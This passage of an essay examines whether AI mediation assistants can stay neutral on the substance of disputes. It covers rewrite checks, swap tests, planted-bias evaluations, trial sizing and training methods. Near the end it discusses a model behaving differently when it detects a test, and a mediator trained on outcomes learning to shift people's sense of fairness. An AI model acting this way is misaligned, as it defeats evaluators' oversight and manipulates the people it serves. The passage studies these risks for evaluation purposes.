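All these standards limit influence on the substance. Susskind (1981), in *Environmental Mediation and the Accountability Problem*, argued that mediators sometimes have a duty to influence it. In one of his cases, mediation helped to convert a power station at Brayton Point in Massachusetts from oil to coal. The public wasn't directly involved, and Susskind feared that the agreement might worsen acid rain across the north-eastern United States. He wanted environmental mediators to consider people who took no part in the negotiations, including future generations,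 and to care whether agreements were just. He accepted that mediators who did this might lose the appearance of neutrality and the trust of the parties.

In an article replying to Susskind, Stulberg argued that a mediator doesn't know what absent people would have wanted and that nobody has authorised the mediator to decide for them. He said the parties should use another procedure if mediation can't protect the public. If the parties knew the mediator had an agenda, they would also say less about which compromises they could accept.

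But Stulberg did not want mediators to ignore injustice. If an employer and a union agreed on a racially discriminatory hiring policy, the mediator should press them on whether it was lawful and whether they would accept it as a principle for everyone. If they persisted, the mediator could withdraw. In practice, such questions put considerable pressure on the parties to change the substance of their agreement, so the two positions are closer than they first appear.

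Stulberg's example of neutral translation also changes the substance. A neighbour demands that a "young hoodlum" not play his stereo between 11 p.m. and 7 a.m. The mediator tells the youth that he could play it every day from 7 a.m. to 11 p.m. This removes the insult, but it offers permission to play music all day, which the neighbour never gave.

The United Nations avoids some of this difficulty by requiring its mediators to be impartial but not neutral. They must treat the parties fairly while upholding certain universal principles, and should be open about the norms that guide them. Gaffney's *Impartiality and Neutrality in Mediation* discusses a harder case, where the parties have unequal power and a mediator who supports the weaker one risks losing both impartiality and neutrality. Gaffney considers calling the mediator "multipartial" instead. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that a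 mediator with close ties to a conflict can sometimes be effective.

An AI in the deposit dispute has the strongest reason to speak up when silence would let someone lose through a mistake or fear. Suppose the landlord says that after three months it is too late to sue. In England, a tenant generally has six years to bring a claim for breach of contract. Correcting the landlord could change the settlement by hundreds of pounds, which would count as a direct effect, but staying silent might lead the tenant to give up a good claim. The assistant could instead suggest that both of them check the time limit with an independent adviser, which leaves the decision with them but still alerts the tenant. If the landlord writes "I know where you live now", the assistant should not treat it as a problem of tone.

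Unequal power is a weaker reason for an AI to intervene on the substance, because the AI may misjudge who has the power. For example, it may assume that a landlord has more power than a tenant because the landlord has more money, when the tenant is a lawyer and the landlord is a pensioner letting out a spare room.

One way to permit such exceptions is to tell both parties in advance and ask for their consent. Stulberg granted that a mediator may pursue particular outcomes if the parties know this and choose to proceed, though he thought this would be closer to hiring an expert than to mediation. A tenant and a landlord could agree that the assistant will correct legal errors and refuse to soften threats, but won't suggest a sum.

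Consent is much less useful when nobody can describe the influence beforehand. In the divorce mediation that Greatbatch and Dingwall recorded, Paul could have agreed to a mediator who sometimes proposed solutions, but he could hardly have agreed to her pattern of questions, because she may not have known that she would follow it.

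## How could one test that an assistant affects only the process?

Testing an AI assistant before people rely on it could reveal influences like the pattern of questions in Paul and Hazel's mediation, so that users can decide whether to accept them. A developer can compare messages with the assistant's rewrites, check how the assistant treats each side, ask people to judge it, or run a trial to measure what its users conclude. Comparing texts is practical for thousands of disputes but reveals little about what anyone concludes. Trials measure conclusions directly but need thousands of participants.

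### Comparing a message with its rewrite

Several of the rewriting studies used an automatic similarity score, which can show that two messages are about the same things but not that they make the same claims. "You knew the boiler was broken" and "You didn't know the boiler was broken" share most of their words and could easily get a high score. All of El-Haj's Arabic rewrites passed such a test, including those that native speakers thought had lost the meaning.

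An entailment test is stricter than Kambhatla and colleagues' check, which tested only for contradictions. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, and researchers have trained classifiers to estimate this. The test should run in both directions. If an assistant rewrites "You stole my deposit" as "You kept my deposit", the original entails the rewrite, so the rewrite adds nothing. But the rewrite doesn't entail the original, because it drops the accusation of theft. A check for contradictions could miss this, since the two sentences are consistent.

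A rewrite that passes the entailment test in both directions makes the same claims as the original, as far as the classifier can tell, but its wording or order can still affect the substance of the dispute. "Half full" and "half empty" entail each other, and so do two summaries that differ only in whether the boiler or the kitchen comes first.

A checklist takes more work but shows which points changed. One person lists every claim, demand and accusation in the original before seeing the rewrite. Another then marks each point as kept, weakened or lost in the rewrite, and notes anything it added. Suppose an assistant turns the tenant's message into this: "I'm upset that you kept my deposit. I think you knew the boiler was broken, and the flat had no heating for three weeks. I hope we can meet in the middle."

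| Point in the original | Wording in the rewrite | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| The landlord has the deposit | "you kept my deposit" | Kept |
| Taking it was dishonest | – | Lost |
| The boiler was broken | "the boiler was broken" | Kept |
| The landlord knew | "I think you knew" | Weaker |
| The problem lasted three weeks | "for three weeks" | Kept |
| The landlord is to blame for the cold | "the flat had no heating" | Lost |
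| The tenants suffered | "no heating" | Weaker |
| (Not in the original) | "meet in the middle" | Added |

If a weakened point counts as half, the rewrite keeps four of the seven points. That total leaves out the most expensive change, an offer to meet in the middle that the tenant never made and that would cost them £500 of a £1,000 deposit. A sensible rule would reject any rewrite that drops an accusation or adds a concession without the sender's approval, however high the total.

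A person or a different model should draw up the list, because a model that overlooks an accusation when rewriting may overlook it again when listing the points. Among the rewriting studies, El-Haj's came closest to this test because the native speakers judged both whether the meaning had survived and whether the model had added anything. However, they gave overall verdicts instead of checking each point.

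Messages also convey things that wouldn't appear in a list of their claims, such as how likely the tenant is to sue. To check whether a rewrite changes these, one group of readers can read the original and another the rewrite, without knowing that an AI was involved. Both groups rate what the sender seems to want and how firmly. Röttger and colleagues ran this test on political opinions, with about ten readers for each paragraph. Ten is enough for an average over thousands of paragraphs but too few to establish that a single message kept its meaning. If readers' ratings of a message have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the averages of two groups of ten has a standard error of about 9. The test would probably miss a rewrite that made the tenant seem 10 points more willing to compromise.

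If blind readers see no difference, both versions give strangers the same impression of the sender, but a fact such as the three weeks may still be missing. A checklist can catch that omission, though it may miss a change in the impression.

In Röttger and colleagues' persuasion experiment, readers gave their opinion before and after each of five paragraphs, one of which was about something unrelated. Any change in opinion after that paragraph shows how much answers drift without a relevant argument. A test of an assistant would benefit from the same control.

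### Exchanging the two sides

A developer can run a swap test on an AI mediator by giving it the same dispute twice, with the sides exchanged the second time, and comparing what it does.

The test should swap only what ought to make no difference, such as the names, the dialects or who writes first. Swapping everything makes no sense in a real dispute, because the landlord holds the money and the tenant had no heating, so a good mediator would ask them different questions. After the swap, the developer can count how often the assistant interrupts each person or suggests a compromise to them.

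Politics is easier to test this way, because many political requests have an obvious counterpart for the other side. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published a large swap test in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). It gave six models 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as arguing for the Democrats' health policy and then for the Republicans'. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded each pair on whether the two answers were similar in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly. The grader also recorded refusals and whether answers acknowledged opposing views.

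| Published | Even-handedness scores |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89%, Llama 4 66% |
| April 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 96%, Claude Opus 4.7 95% |
| October 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, all 99% |

The April scores come from an Anthropic update on its election safeguards. The October scores come from *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article in The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site, about Anthropic's announcement before the US midterm elections. The site did not find how many pairs the October run used or which model graded them.

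The 2025 test did not compare the companies' models on quite equal terms. The Claude models had Anthropic's standing instructions, which include guidance on political balance, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no standing instructions. Anthropic acknowledges that such instructions can make an appreciable difference.

A model that scores 99% could still have a serious bias. The 2025 test averaged nine pairs per topic, so a model could fail every pair on one topic, such as rent control, and score 99.3% overall. Rent control might be the only topic that matters for an assistant that handles housing disputes.

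The grader can also be wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs, compared with 85% agreement between people in a similar exercise. But two models can agree because they overlook the same slant. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes a more specific problem, found after GPT-5 regraded 250 prompts. The grader sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. An AI mediator could pass the same way if it told the tenant "I understand your frustration" but gave only the landlord practical help.

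Running each pair once may miss a bias too. The Stochastic Parrot tested two of the new Claude models on 36 pairs, and its judges found 34 to 36 of them even-handed. With so few pairs, those results are compatible with a true rate from 82% to 100%. It also repeated some requests, and GPT-6 Luna, an OpenAI model, refused the Republican version of one email request in 7 of 10 attempts and the Democratic version in 1 of 10. If those are the true rates, running each version once has only a 63% chance of showing the model refusing the Republican version and helping with the Democratic one.

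### Grading answers for several kinds of bias

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes a different approach. OpenAI wrote about 500 questions on 100 topics, with five versions of each, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. GPT-5 then graded the models' answers from 0 (no bias) to 1 for

- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's slant
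- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering the sides unequally
- refusing to engage without a good reason.

OpenAI's standard allows a model to mirror the user's tone as long as its reasoning, coverage and facts stay neutral. This resembles the distinction between process and substance, except that a dispute assistant is supposed to calm an angry tone rather than mirror it. The second item on the list is especially relevant to disputes because an assistant helping a furious tenant could easily make the accusations worse.

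The GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower for bias than their predecessors, whose worst scores were 0.107 for GPT-4o and 0.138 for o3. Charged questions produced more bias than neutral ones, and charged liberal questions produced the most. A version of GPT-5 graded other versions of GPT-5, which might have made some biases harder to find. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero, so a developer should compare an assistant with a good human answer rather than a perfect score.

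OpenAI also applied the method to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of responses showed signs of political bias, but most of that traffic had nothing to do with politics. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues. If the share were similar for ChatGPT, 0.01% of all responses would be about 0.17% of the political ones, which is still low.

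*Most prominent AI chatbots have liberal bias, new study finds* (Wulfsohn, 2026) reports that The Washington Post's test found left-leaning bias in ChatGPT 80% of the time. This doesn't contradict the companies' much more favorable scores. A model can help both parties equally well when asked to argue their case and still lean left when asked a question directly, so an AI mediator needs to pass both kinds of test.

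### Does the assistant give away which side it favours?

If an AI mediator has been told not to reveal its assessment of a dispute, a developer could test whether it succeeds by first asking the same model, in a separate conversation, which side has the better case. The developer could then take a set of disputes in which the model favours each side half the time, remove everything the parties wrote, and train a classifier to predict the model's verdict from its messages as mediator. The classifier corresponds to Sher and McKenzie's listener, who learns something from the speaker's choice of words.

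If the mediator's messages reveal nothing, the classifier will be right about half the time. On 1,000 new disputes, its accuracy would usually fall between 47% and 53% by chance, so 60% would be clear evidence that the messages reveal something. Some of that may come from the facts, which even a fair mediator has to mention. "The tenant's dated photographs", for example, is a clue to who has the better case. To account for this, a second classifier could make the same prediction from a bare list of the facts. If it gets 58% right and the one given the messages gets 66%, the 8-point difference is a better measure of leakage.

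This test is still a proposal. A mediator could pass it while pushing everyone towards splitting the deposit, since that favours neither side. If one classifier finds nothing, a better one might still find something, as might a landlord who knows the tenant well.

In *Spontaneous Persuasion*, Poungpeth, Clark and Mitra (2026) have already counted the persuasive techniques in models' ordinary answers. They turned 40 Reddit posts into questions about marketing, politics, mental health and general knowledge, and used these to simulate 6,000 conversations with five models. In some conversations, they told the model to be persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Flash, one of the five models, then labelled the answers using a list of 40 techniques.

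Even without instructions to persuade, 7,654 of 7,657 answers contained at least one persuasion technique. The most common were appeals to logic (68.9% of answers) and framing (34.3%). Among 372 popular human replies to the same posts, 63.4% contained at least one technique.

These numbers are less alarming than they sound. An appeal to logic can simply be a reason, and a mediator who never gave reasons would be hard to work with. Models also tend to write long answers, which have room for more techniques. Poungpeth and colleagues point out that finding a technique in a message doesn't show that the message persuades anyone. Their human annotators agreed well overall, with a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.85, but this fell to 0.60 when every technique counted equally, which suggests that the rarer ones were harder to identify.

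A total count is therefore a poor test, but the pattern can be informative. When Poungpeth and colleagues told the models to persuade, framing rose by 18.4 percentage points, and prompts for the user to reflect fell by 17.6 points to 3.7% of answers. A developer could check whether an AI mediator's messages look more like the ordinary answers or the persuasive ones, and whether they put more pressure on the tenant than on the landlord. Paul and Hazel's mediator might well pass this check despite her influence, because she exerted it mostly by leaving certain questions unasked.

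### Asking people on both sides

Stray's maximum equal approval turns people's judgements into a measurement. Researchers show an answer to people on each side of an issue and ask whether it fairly includes their view, given that it may include other views as well. They then choose the answer with the highest approval that all sides can reach at once. Suppose panels of tenants and landlords judge three summaries of the deposit dispute:

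| Summary | Tenants who approve | Landlords who approve |
|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | 55% |
| B | 70% | 70% |
| C | 50% | 50% |

A and B have the same average, but Stray's rule selects B because the two groups approve of it equally. They also approve of C equally, but C satisfies fewer people. Stray compares the idea to Wikipedia's policy of writing from a neutral point of view. His 2025 article is a proposal, and he has a project under way to build evaluations from it.

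Political opponents sometimes agree about which way an assistant is biased. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study in which both Republicans and Democrats saw a left-leaning slant in models' answers. Partisans may call any answer biased if it doesn't favour them, but Democrats had no obvious motive to report a left-leaning slant, which makes their judgement more credible.

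### Why a test needs planted bias

If judges read an assistant's conversations and see no bias, either there was none or they couldn't see it. Developers can tell which by slipping in some conversations that they have deliberately made biased.

The makers of Sway, a platform on which an AI called Guide joins students' debates, have tested whether Guide favours a side. According to the Sway leaflet, more than 600 Americans with varied politics evaluated real transcripts on several topics. They perceived no bias towards either side, but did detect bias when the researchers had introduced it. This is much stronger evidence than the survey in which students said Guide treated both sides with equal respect, because that survey had no biased version of Guide for comparison.

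A made-up example shows how much the judges' sensitivity matters. Suppose judges call 10% of perfectly fair transcripts biased, and flag 12% of an assistant's real ones. If they catch 80% of transcripts with planted bias, the share x of real transcripts that are biased satisfies

0.80x + 0.10(1 − x) = 0.12,

so x is about 3%. If they catch only 15% of the planted ones, the same calculation gives 40%. Without planted bias, nobody would know which of these very different assistants they had tested.

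The planted bias also has to resemble the bias people fear. Judges will easily spot a Guide that calls one student's view absurd, but may miss one that asks that student slightly harder questions. The leaflet doesn't give the size or type of the bias Sway's researchers planted. Ideally, developers would plant biases of several strengths and report the weakest one that judges reliably notice.

Noticing a bias doesn't protect people from it. PsyPost reports on experiments in which people talked to deliberately biased models. About half the participants identified the bias afterwards, but it had influenced them just as much as those who hadn't. Yale University's *AI's hidden bias* (2026) describes a study in which AI summaries of historical events shifted people's social and political opinions, even though nobody had asked the AI to persuade them. To find out how an assistant affects people's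 conclusions, a developer has to measure those conclusions.

### How many people would a trial need?

The most direct test is to randomly assign disputes to have the assistant or not, then compare the conclusions. To support a claim that the assistant doesn't change the conclusions, researchers need an equivalence test with a margin they set before seeing the data.

Suppose people rate on a scale from 0 to 100 how much of the deposit the landlord should return, and researchers decide that an average effect of less than 2 points wouldn't matter. They calculate a 90% confidence interval for the difference between the groups. If all of it lies between −2 and 2, the assistant passes at the 5% level. The number of people needed in each group is

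n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)² / δ².

- σ is the standard deviation of the ratings, here 20.
- δ is the margin, here 2.
- z₁ is 1.645, which corresponds to the 5% level.
- z₂ is 1.282, which gives an assistant with no effect at all an 80% chance of passing.

The test therefore needs n = 2 × 400 × 8.564 / 4, or about 1,713 people per group. With that many, the assistant passes only if the measured difference is within about 0.9 points of zero. A margin of 5 points would need only about 274 people per group, because the required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the margin.

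A trial needs more people to show that an assistant is acceptable if the assistant has a small effect than if it has none. If the true effect is 1 point, an 80% chance of passing with the 2-point margin requires nearly 5,000 people per group. Asking everyone the same question before the dispute can make the trial much smaller. If the earlier and later ratings have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the earlier ones would reduce the required 1,713 people per group to about 617.

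People in a dispute also influence each other, so two of them provide less information than two strangers would. If the final ratings within each pair have a correlation of 0.2, each group needs 20% more people, or about 2,056. When the outcome is the amount of money the pair agrees on, each pair provides only one data point. With a margin of £20 and a standard deviation of £200, the trial would need 1,713 pairs, or 3,426 people, in each group.

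There is no formula for choosing the margin, because it depends on what is in dispute. Two points might mean £20 of a £1,000 deposit, which few tenants would worry about. In the persuasion experiment by Röttger and colleagues, AI-written paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points further than human-written ones, which would count as negligible under a two-point margin. In the experiment where people chatted with language models, they shifted towards Joe Biden by up to two percentage points, which Stray notes is more than Donald Trump's margin in the 2024 popular vote. An assistant for political discussions therefore needs a narrower margin, and a much larger trial, than one for deposit disputes.

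Argyle and colleagues' gun-law experiment had about 520 people per group, which could have supported a margin of roughly 3.6 points on a scale like this one, even ignoring the pairing.

### Measuring spread and using placebos

If an assistant moves both sides equally far towards the middle, the average rating doesn't change, so researchers should compare the spread of ratings as well. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, 1,713 people per group would also be enough to show that the standard deviations differ by less than about 7%.

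A change in spread of that size is quite possible. Röttger and colleagues found that AI assistance reduced the standard deviation of readers' ratings of how confident writers seemed from 24.1 to 20.5, or 15%. Readers' impressions became more uniform on 22 of the 29 dimensions they rated. The study measured impressions of writers rather than the conclusions people reached, but an assistant could have a similar effect on settlements.

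The trial should also record which side moved towards the other. If researchers randomly give a rewriting assistant to either the tenant or the landlord, they can check whether settlements shift towards the person who has it. An overall average would hide this shift, because the gains for assisted tenants and assisted landlords would cancel out.

A simple trial with and without the assistant can't separate the effect of better listening from the assistant's direct effect. Placebo rewrites would help. In one extra group, the assistant would step in just as often but correct only spelling and punctuation. In another, it would offer only rewrites that people had already checked for lost claims and added concessions. With made-up results for a £1,000 deposit, the comparison might look like this:

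| Group | Average amount returned |
|---|---|
| No assistant | £480 |
| Spelling corrections only | £480 |
| Checked rewrites | £540 |
| Full assistant | £590 |

The spelling group shows that interruptions and tidier messages made no difference. The checked rewrites raised the average by £60, presumably because people listened better. The full assistant added another £50. It might be leaking, or it might be better at calming people. To tell which, researchers would need to measure how well each person listened in every group. The Stanford experiments on Socratic dialogue used grammar correction as a similar comparison, but nobody seems to have tested a dispute assistant with all four groups.

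### Combining the tests

A developer could put these tests in order of cost, so that an assistant with obvious faults never reaches an expensive trial:

1. Write down what the assistant may do, and fix the margins for the average and the spread.
2. Run entailment tests and checklists on thousands of rewrites, including some with planted omissions and concessions.
3. Put whole simulated disputes through a swap test, several times each, and see whether a classifier can guess which side the assistant favours.
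4. Ask tenants and landlords to judge transcripts, some of which contain planted bias of different strengths.
5. Run the trial with placebo groups, plus a small group whose assistant is deliberately slanted. If the slanted assistant changes nothing, the trial wasn't sensitive enough to clear the real one.
6. After release, repeat the cheaper tests on real disputes whose participants agree to it.

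Researchers should use the slanted assistant only in role-plays with token payments, where it can't cost anyone a real deposit, and should tell participants about it afterwards.

An assistant could pass all of these tests and still influence people who use it for a long time. Anthropic's swap test covers one answer to one short request, and most experiments with people last minutes. Someone who lets an assistant soften every message for a year might gradually stop making accusations at all, including justified ones. Only a year-long trial would show this, and the developer would probably have replaced the model by the time it ended.

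Testing enough subjects is also difficult. In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) had six models write about 107 policy proposals before the 2026 Swedish election. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks and three ways of framing the request, which produced 148,302 responses. No model had a clear overall preference for a party, but the stance of the text depended on the issue and the task. They point out that a model can look neutral on a left–right scale and still favour environmental protection on one issue and tough policing on another.

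Covering the same range with trials would be impractical, because 107 separate trials with 1,713 people per group would need about 367,000 participants. Text tests can cover that many topics, and researchers can use the results to choose a few for trials. Picking some others at random would help catch anything the text tests miss.

Finally, a model may behave differently when it is tested. Simulated disputes tend to be tidier than real ones, and a model that can recognise them might stay out of the substance only in tests. OpenAI's check on real traffic partly addresses this, and the developer of a dispute assistant could similarly compare its behaviour in tests and in real disputes. If the assistant proposes terms in 5% of its messages in tests and 20% in real disputes, the test results don't reflect how it behaves in use. Even if the rates matched, the effects could differ, because a tenant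 who badly needs the money may respond to the same suggestion very differently from a volunteer in a role-play.

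## Can an assistant be trained to leave the substance alone?

A developer whose assistant fails these tests can rewrite its instructions, change its training or restrict what it can do. Rewriting the instructions takes the least work, and the largest AI companies already publish their assistants' instructions.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. The first version, from 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind", as Mowshowitz notes in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. A model could follow that rule by withholding a good argument, which was Stray's objection to an AI that never persuades. In a later version, OpenAI wanted models to be objective by default and not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. It counted selective emphasis and the omission of viewpoints as steering, so the rule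 covered some of the ways wording can reveal a preference.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including human agency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage about a user who might later regret sending an angry email. The model can raise that possibility, but it shouldn't treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision. By that standard, an assistant may ask the tenant whether they really mean "stole", but it shouldn't change the word to "kept" because it expects the tenant to calm down.

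*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out Anthropic's intentions for its Claude models. It compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who all serve people with deep disagreements. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, prefer neutral words to loaded ones, keep its opinions on divisive issues to itself and respect people's right to reach their own conclusions. The preference for neutral words suits a mediator speaking in their own voice, but an assistant that applied it when rewriting the tenant's message would remove the accusation of theft.

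Anthropic uses *Claude's Constitution* at several stages of training, and Claude uses it to produce some of the training data. Even so, Anthropic acknowledges in the preface to the current version that Claude's behaviour might not always match it. Written rules can also be ambiguous. OpenAI found this when it had a model rank answers by how well they followed its Model Spec. One rule was that models should generally "fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum", and different readings of it would produce different rankings. A rule to improve the tone and leave the substance alone is at least as ambiguous.

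Better wording also can't make a model fully neutral. In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Jillian Fisher and colleagues trace this to disagreement about what neutrality is, and to bias from the training data, the algorithms and users' questions. But they think neutrality can be a matter of degree, and propose ways to approximate it. A model might decline to answer, present several reasonable views or be open about its bias. Society could also have models with different leanings.

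Some of these suit voters better than people in a dispute. A voter can consult several chatbots, but a tenant and a landlord share one mediator. If the mediator declines to discuss whether the landlord may keep the deposit, that favors the landlord, who already has the money.

Companies with similar aims can also produce models with different defaults. In their study of Swedish policy proposals, Bruinsma and colleagues found that ChatGPT produced neutral or ambivalent text more often than the other models, including Claude.

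### An instruction that didn't work and a selection method that did

Röttger and colleagues tested whether a specific instruction could stop AI from making people's political opinions seem more extreme. They recruited 769 new writers, who each gave bullet points on three propositions. For one proposition, an AI turned the bullet points into a paragraph as usual. For another, it did so with an extra instruction, and for the third, the researchers' software chose among several AI paragraphs. The order of these three methods was random. A panel of 2,543 readers rated the AI paragraphs and the writers' own.

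The extra 113-word instruction told the AI that its paragraphs tend to make writers seem more extreme, that most writers dislike this, and that it should not distort the writer's stance. With the instruction, writers still seemed 6.2 points more extreme than in their own words, compared with 7.4 points without it. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.08).

The selection method relied on two reward models, which are models trained to score text. Both had learned from the readers' ratings in the main study. It worked like this:

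1. One reward model read the bullet points and predicted where readers would place the writer's own paragraph on a stance scale from 0 to 100.
2. The AI wrote ten candidate paragraphs.
3. The other reward model predicted where readers would place each candidate.
4. The software picked the candidate that came closest to the writer's predicted extremity, meaning the distance from the midpoint of 50.

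A candidate that was too extreme lost 0.688 per point, and one that was too moderate lost 0.448, because more writers had objected to seeming extreme. Suppose the writer's own paragraph would score 70, which is 20 points from the midpoint. The software would pick a candidate at 62, which is 8 points too moderate and loses 3.6, over one at 76, which is 6 points too extreme and loses 4.1.

Selection cut the distortion by 54.6%, from 7.4 points to 3.4. But writers strictly preferred the AI's paragraph to their own less often, in 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%.

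The scoring rule uses only the distance from 50, so it counts a paragraph at 30 as a perfect match for a writer at 70, even though the paragraph takes the opposite side. An AI given the writer's bullet points will seldom switch sides, but GPT-4 did reverse some writers' positions when it reworded their Reddit replies. For a dispute assistant, the rule should compare the positions themselves.

The prediction from bullet points was also off by 9.3 points on average, more than the distortion it was supposed to correct, though some of that error is noise in the readers' ratings. A rewriting assistant wouldn't need this prediction because it has the sender's full message, so the same reward model could score the original and the rewrite.

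### Why seeming less extreme meant seeming less confident

Selection also weakened effects that writers welcomed. The AI's boosts to writers' perceived confidence and clarity each shrank by about 27%, and its boost to their perceived knowledge shrank by 17%.

Across the studies, writers who seemed more extreme also seemed more confident (a correlation of 0.60), clearer (0.52) and more knowledgeable (0.28). Readers judge all these traits from the wording alone, and "Vaccination should be compulsory" is clearer, more confident and more extreme than "On balance, there may be a case for making vaccination compulsory". Software that selects the less extreme paragraph will therefore tend to pick one with more qualifications. The more closely a trait was correlated with extremity, the more selection weakened it.

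Röttger and colleagues think this trade-off may be difficult to resolve fully. There is still some room for improvement, because a correlation of 0.60 leaves 64% of the variation in confidence unexplained. A sentence can be both confident and moderate, such as "I am certain that both sides have a point." The software chose based on stance alone, so a version that also scored clarity might keep more of what writers liked.

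### Rewarding civility and meaning together

Selection doesn't change the model that writes the text. Reinforcement learning does, by scoring a model's answers and making high-scoring ones more likely in future. Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Text Detoxification*, used it to train two small open models to rewrite abusive sentences. The models first learned from a small set of human rewrites. They then wrote four versions of each abusive sentence and received, for each version,

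reward = λ × (probability that it is non-toxic) + (similarity to the original).

Separate models supplied the two scores, and λ set the weight on civility. Training favoured versions that scored above the average of the four. The table shows how the better of the two models did on familiar data and on a dataset unlike its training data. The joint score is the product of the other three scores for each sentence, averaged across sentences.

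| | Non-toxic | Similarity | Fluent | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rewrites | 95.5 | 77.3 | 88.2 | 65.4 |
| Trained model | 96.0 | 82.4 | 88.4 | 69.6 |
| Trained model, unfamiliar data | 71.0 | 83.3 | 88.3 | 51.3 |

The model scored higher than people on similarity to the original, but that doesn't establish that it kept more of the meaning. An unchanged copy would get the highest similarity score, and a person who rewords the same accusation may get a lower one.

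Adding the two scores also lets a gain in civility offset a loss of meaning. Suppose λ is 1 and a rewrite that keeps the tenant's accusation gets 0.70 for civility and 0.90 for similarity, a total of 1.60. A vaguer rewrite that gets 0.99 for civility and 0.65 for similarity scores higher, with a total of 1.64.

The training instructions also conflict. The model had to remove threats and "politically sensitive material" while preserving the original viewpoint, so it could delete the tenant's warning about going to court. For comparison, the researchers showed untrained models a sample rewrite of a complaint that the Catholic Church is more welcoming to an unrepentant rapist than to a married gay person. The rewrite reads "The church is full of unrighteous people".

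*AMEND* (Wang, 2026) sets a minimum score for meaning so that civility can't make up for lost meaning. A small language model writes three versions of a sentence: a light edit, a change of tone and a fuller paraphrase. Three critics then score toxicity, meaning and fluency separately, without information about how each version was produced. The system rejects any version that scores below 0.72 for meaning or 0.70 for fluency. The vague rewrite with 0.65 would fail. The system ranks the remaining versions by a weighted score, with 55% for low toxicity, 30% for meaning and 15% for fluency. If the top version still contains toxic words, the system tries once to repair it.

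On 100 test sentences, 87.7% of the results contained no words from a list of toxic terms, compared with 81.7% for an earlier version that allowed more rounds of rewriting. The joint score rose from 0.611 to 0.660, but it isn't comparable with the one in the table because Wang measured meaning by counting the words a result shared with a human rewrite.

Counts of shared words, like similarity scores, can miss a reversal of meaning. If the human version is "You knew the boiler was broken", then "You never knew the boiler was broken" scores 0.92 out of 1, while "You were aware the boiler didn't work" scores only 0.46.

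AMEND's meaning critic also has to check for changes such as an added "never", so the system may preserve meaning better than these scores can show. But the same small model acts as the writer and all the critics, so it could miss the same accusation both when writing and when checking. AMEND involves no training, though a developer could build its minimum into a training reward. For disputes, the reward could be based on a checklist of claims instead of a similarity score, and be zero for any rewrite that fails the checklist.

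Rewrites also need checking for additions. *Detoxifying Toxic Communication* (Arshadi Soufiani, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that most of a workplace tool's rewrites scored above 0.9 for similarity of meaning. In one of the paper's examples, someone tells a colleague who misses deadlines that "maybe this project is too much for you". The rewrite proposes discussing a smaller project or "additional support", which the sender never offered.

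### Removing the reason to steer

These rewards apply to single messages. An AI mediator rewarded for how whole disputes end could learn to change what people think is fair, because that may be the easiest way to get them to agree.

Sebastian Farquhar, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt proposed a remedy for this kind of problem in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022). The developer first identifies a "delicate" part of the world that the AI should have no reason to manipulate. In a dispute, that could be M, the parties' views about what is fair. Ordinary training looks for the behaviour a that maximises the average reward E[R(a, M(a))], where M(a) is what people think after the AI has behaved that way. The path-specific version maximises

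E[R(a, M(0))],

where M(0) is what they would have thought without the AI. The AI then gets no credit for results that it achieves by changing their views.

In a made-up example, the reward is the share of disputes that end in agreement:

| The mediator's habit | Agreement in practice | Agreement if views had stayed as they would have been without the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Restating each side's point | 57% | 55% |
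| Hinting that a court would split the deposit | 75% | 42% |

Ordinary training would reinforce the hints, while path-specific training would reinforce the restatements. A penalty for changing minds would give the mediator a reason to keep the landlord from seeing the tenant's photographs. Path-specific training avoids this problem because the mediator neither gains nor loses if the photographs change the landlord's mind.

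The last column is the difficult one because nobody can observe it. A developer would need a reliable model of how people in disputes form their views, and simulated tenants and landlords may not behave like real ones. The method also removes only the incentive to influence people. A mediator could still influence them by accident, and views about a deposit may be quite easy to shift.

A system that recommends videos can increase viewing by changing what people like. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Micah Carroll and colleagues used records of past behaviour to predict how a new recommender would change users' preferences before its release. They considered some changes safe, such as those that would happen without interference, and penalised changes outside that range. In simulations, the penalised recommenders avoided manipulation and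 still kept users engaged.

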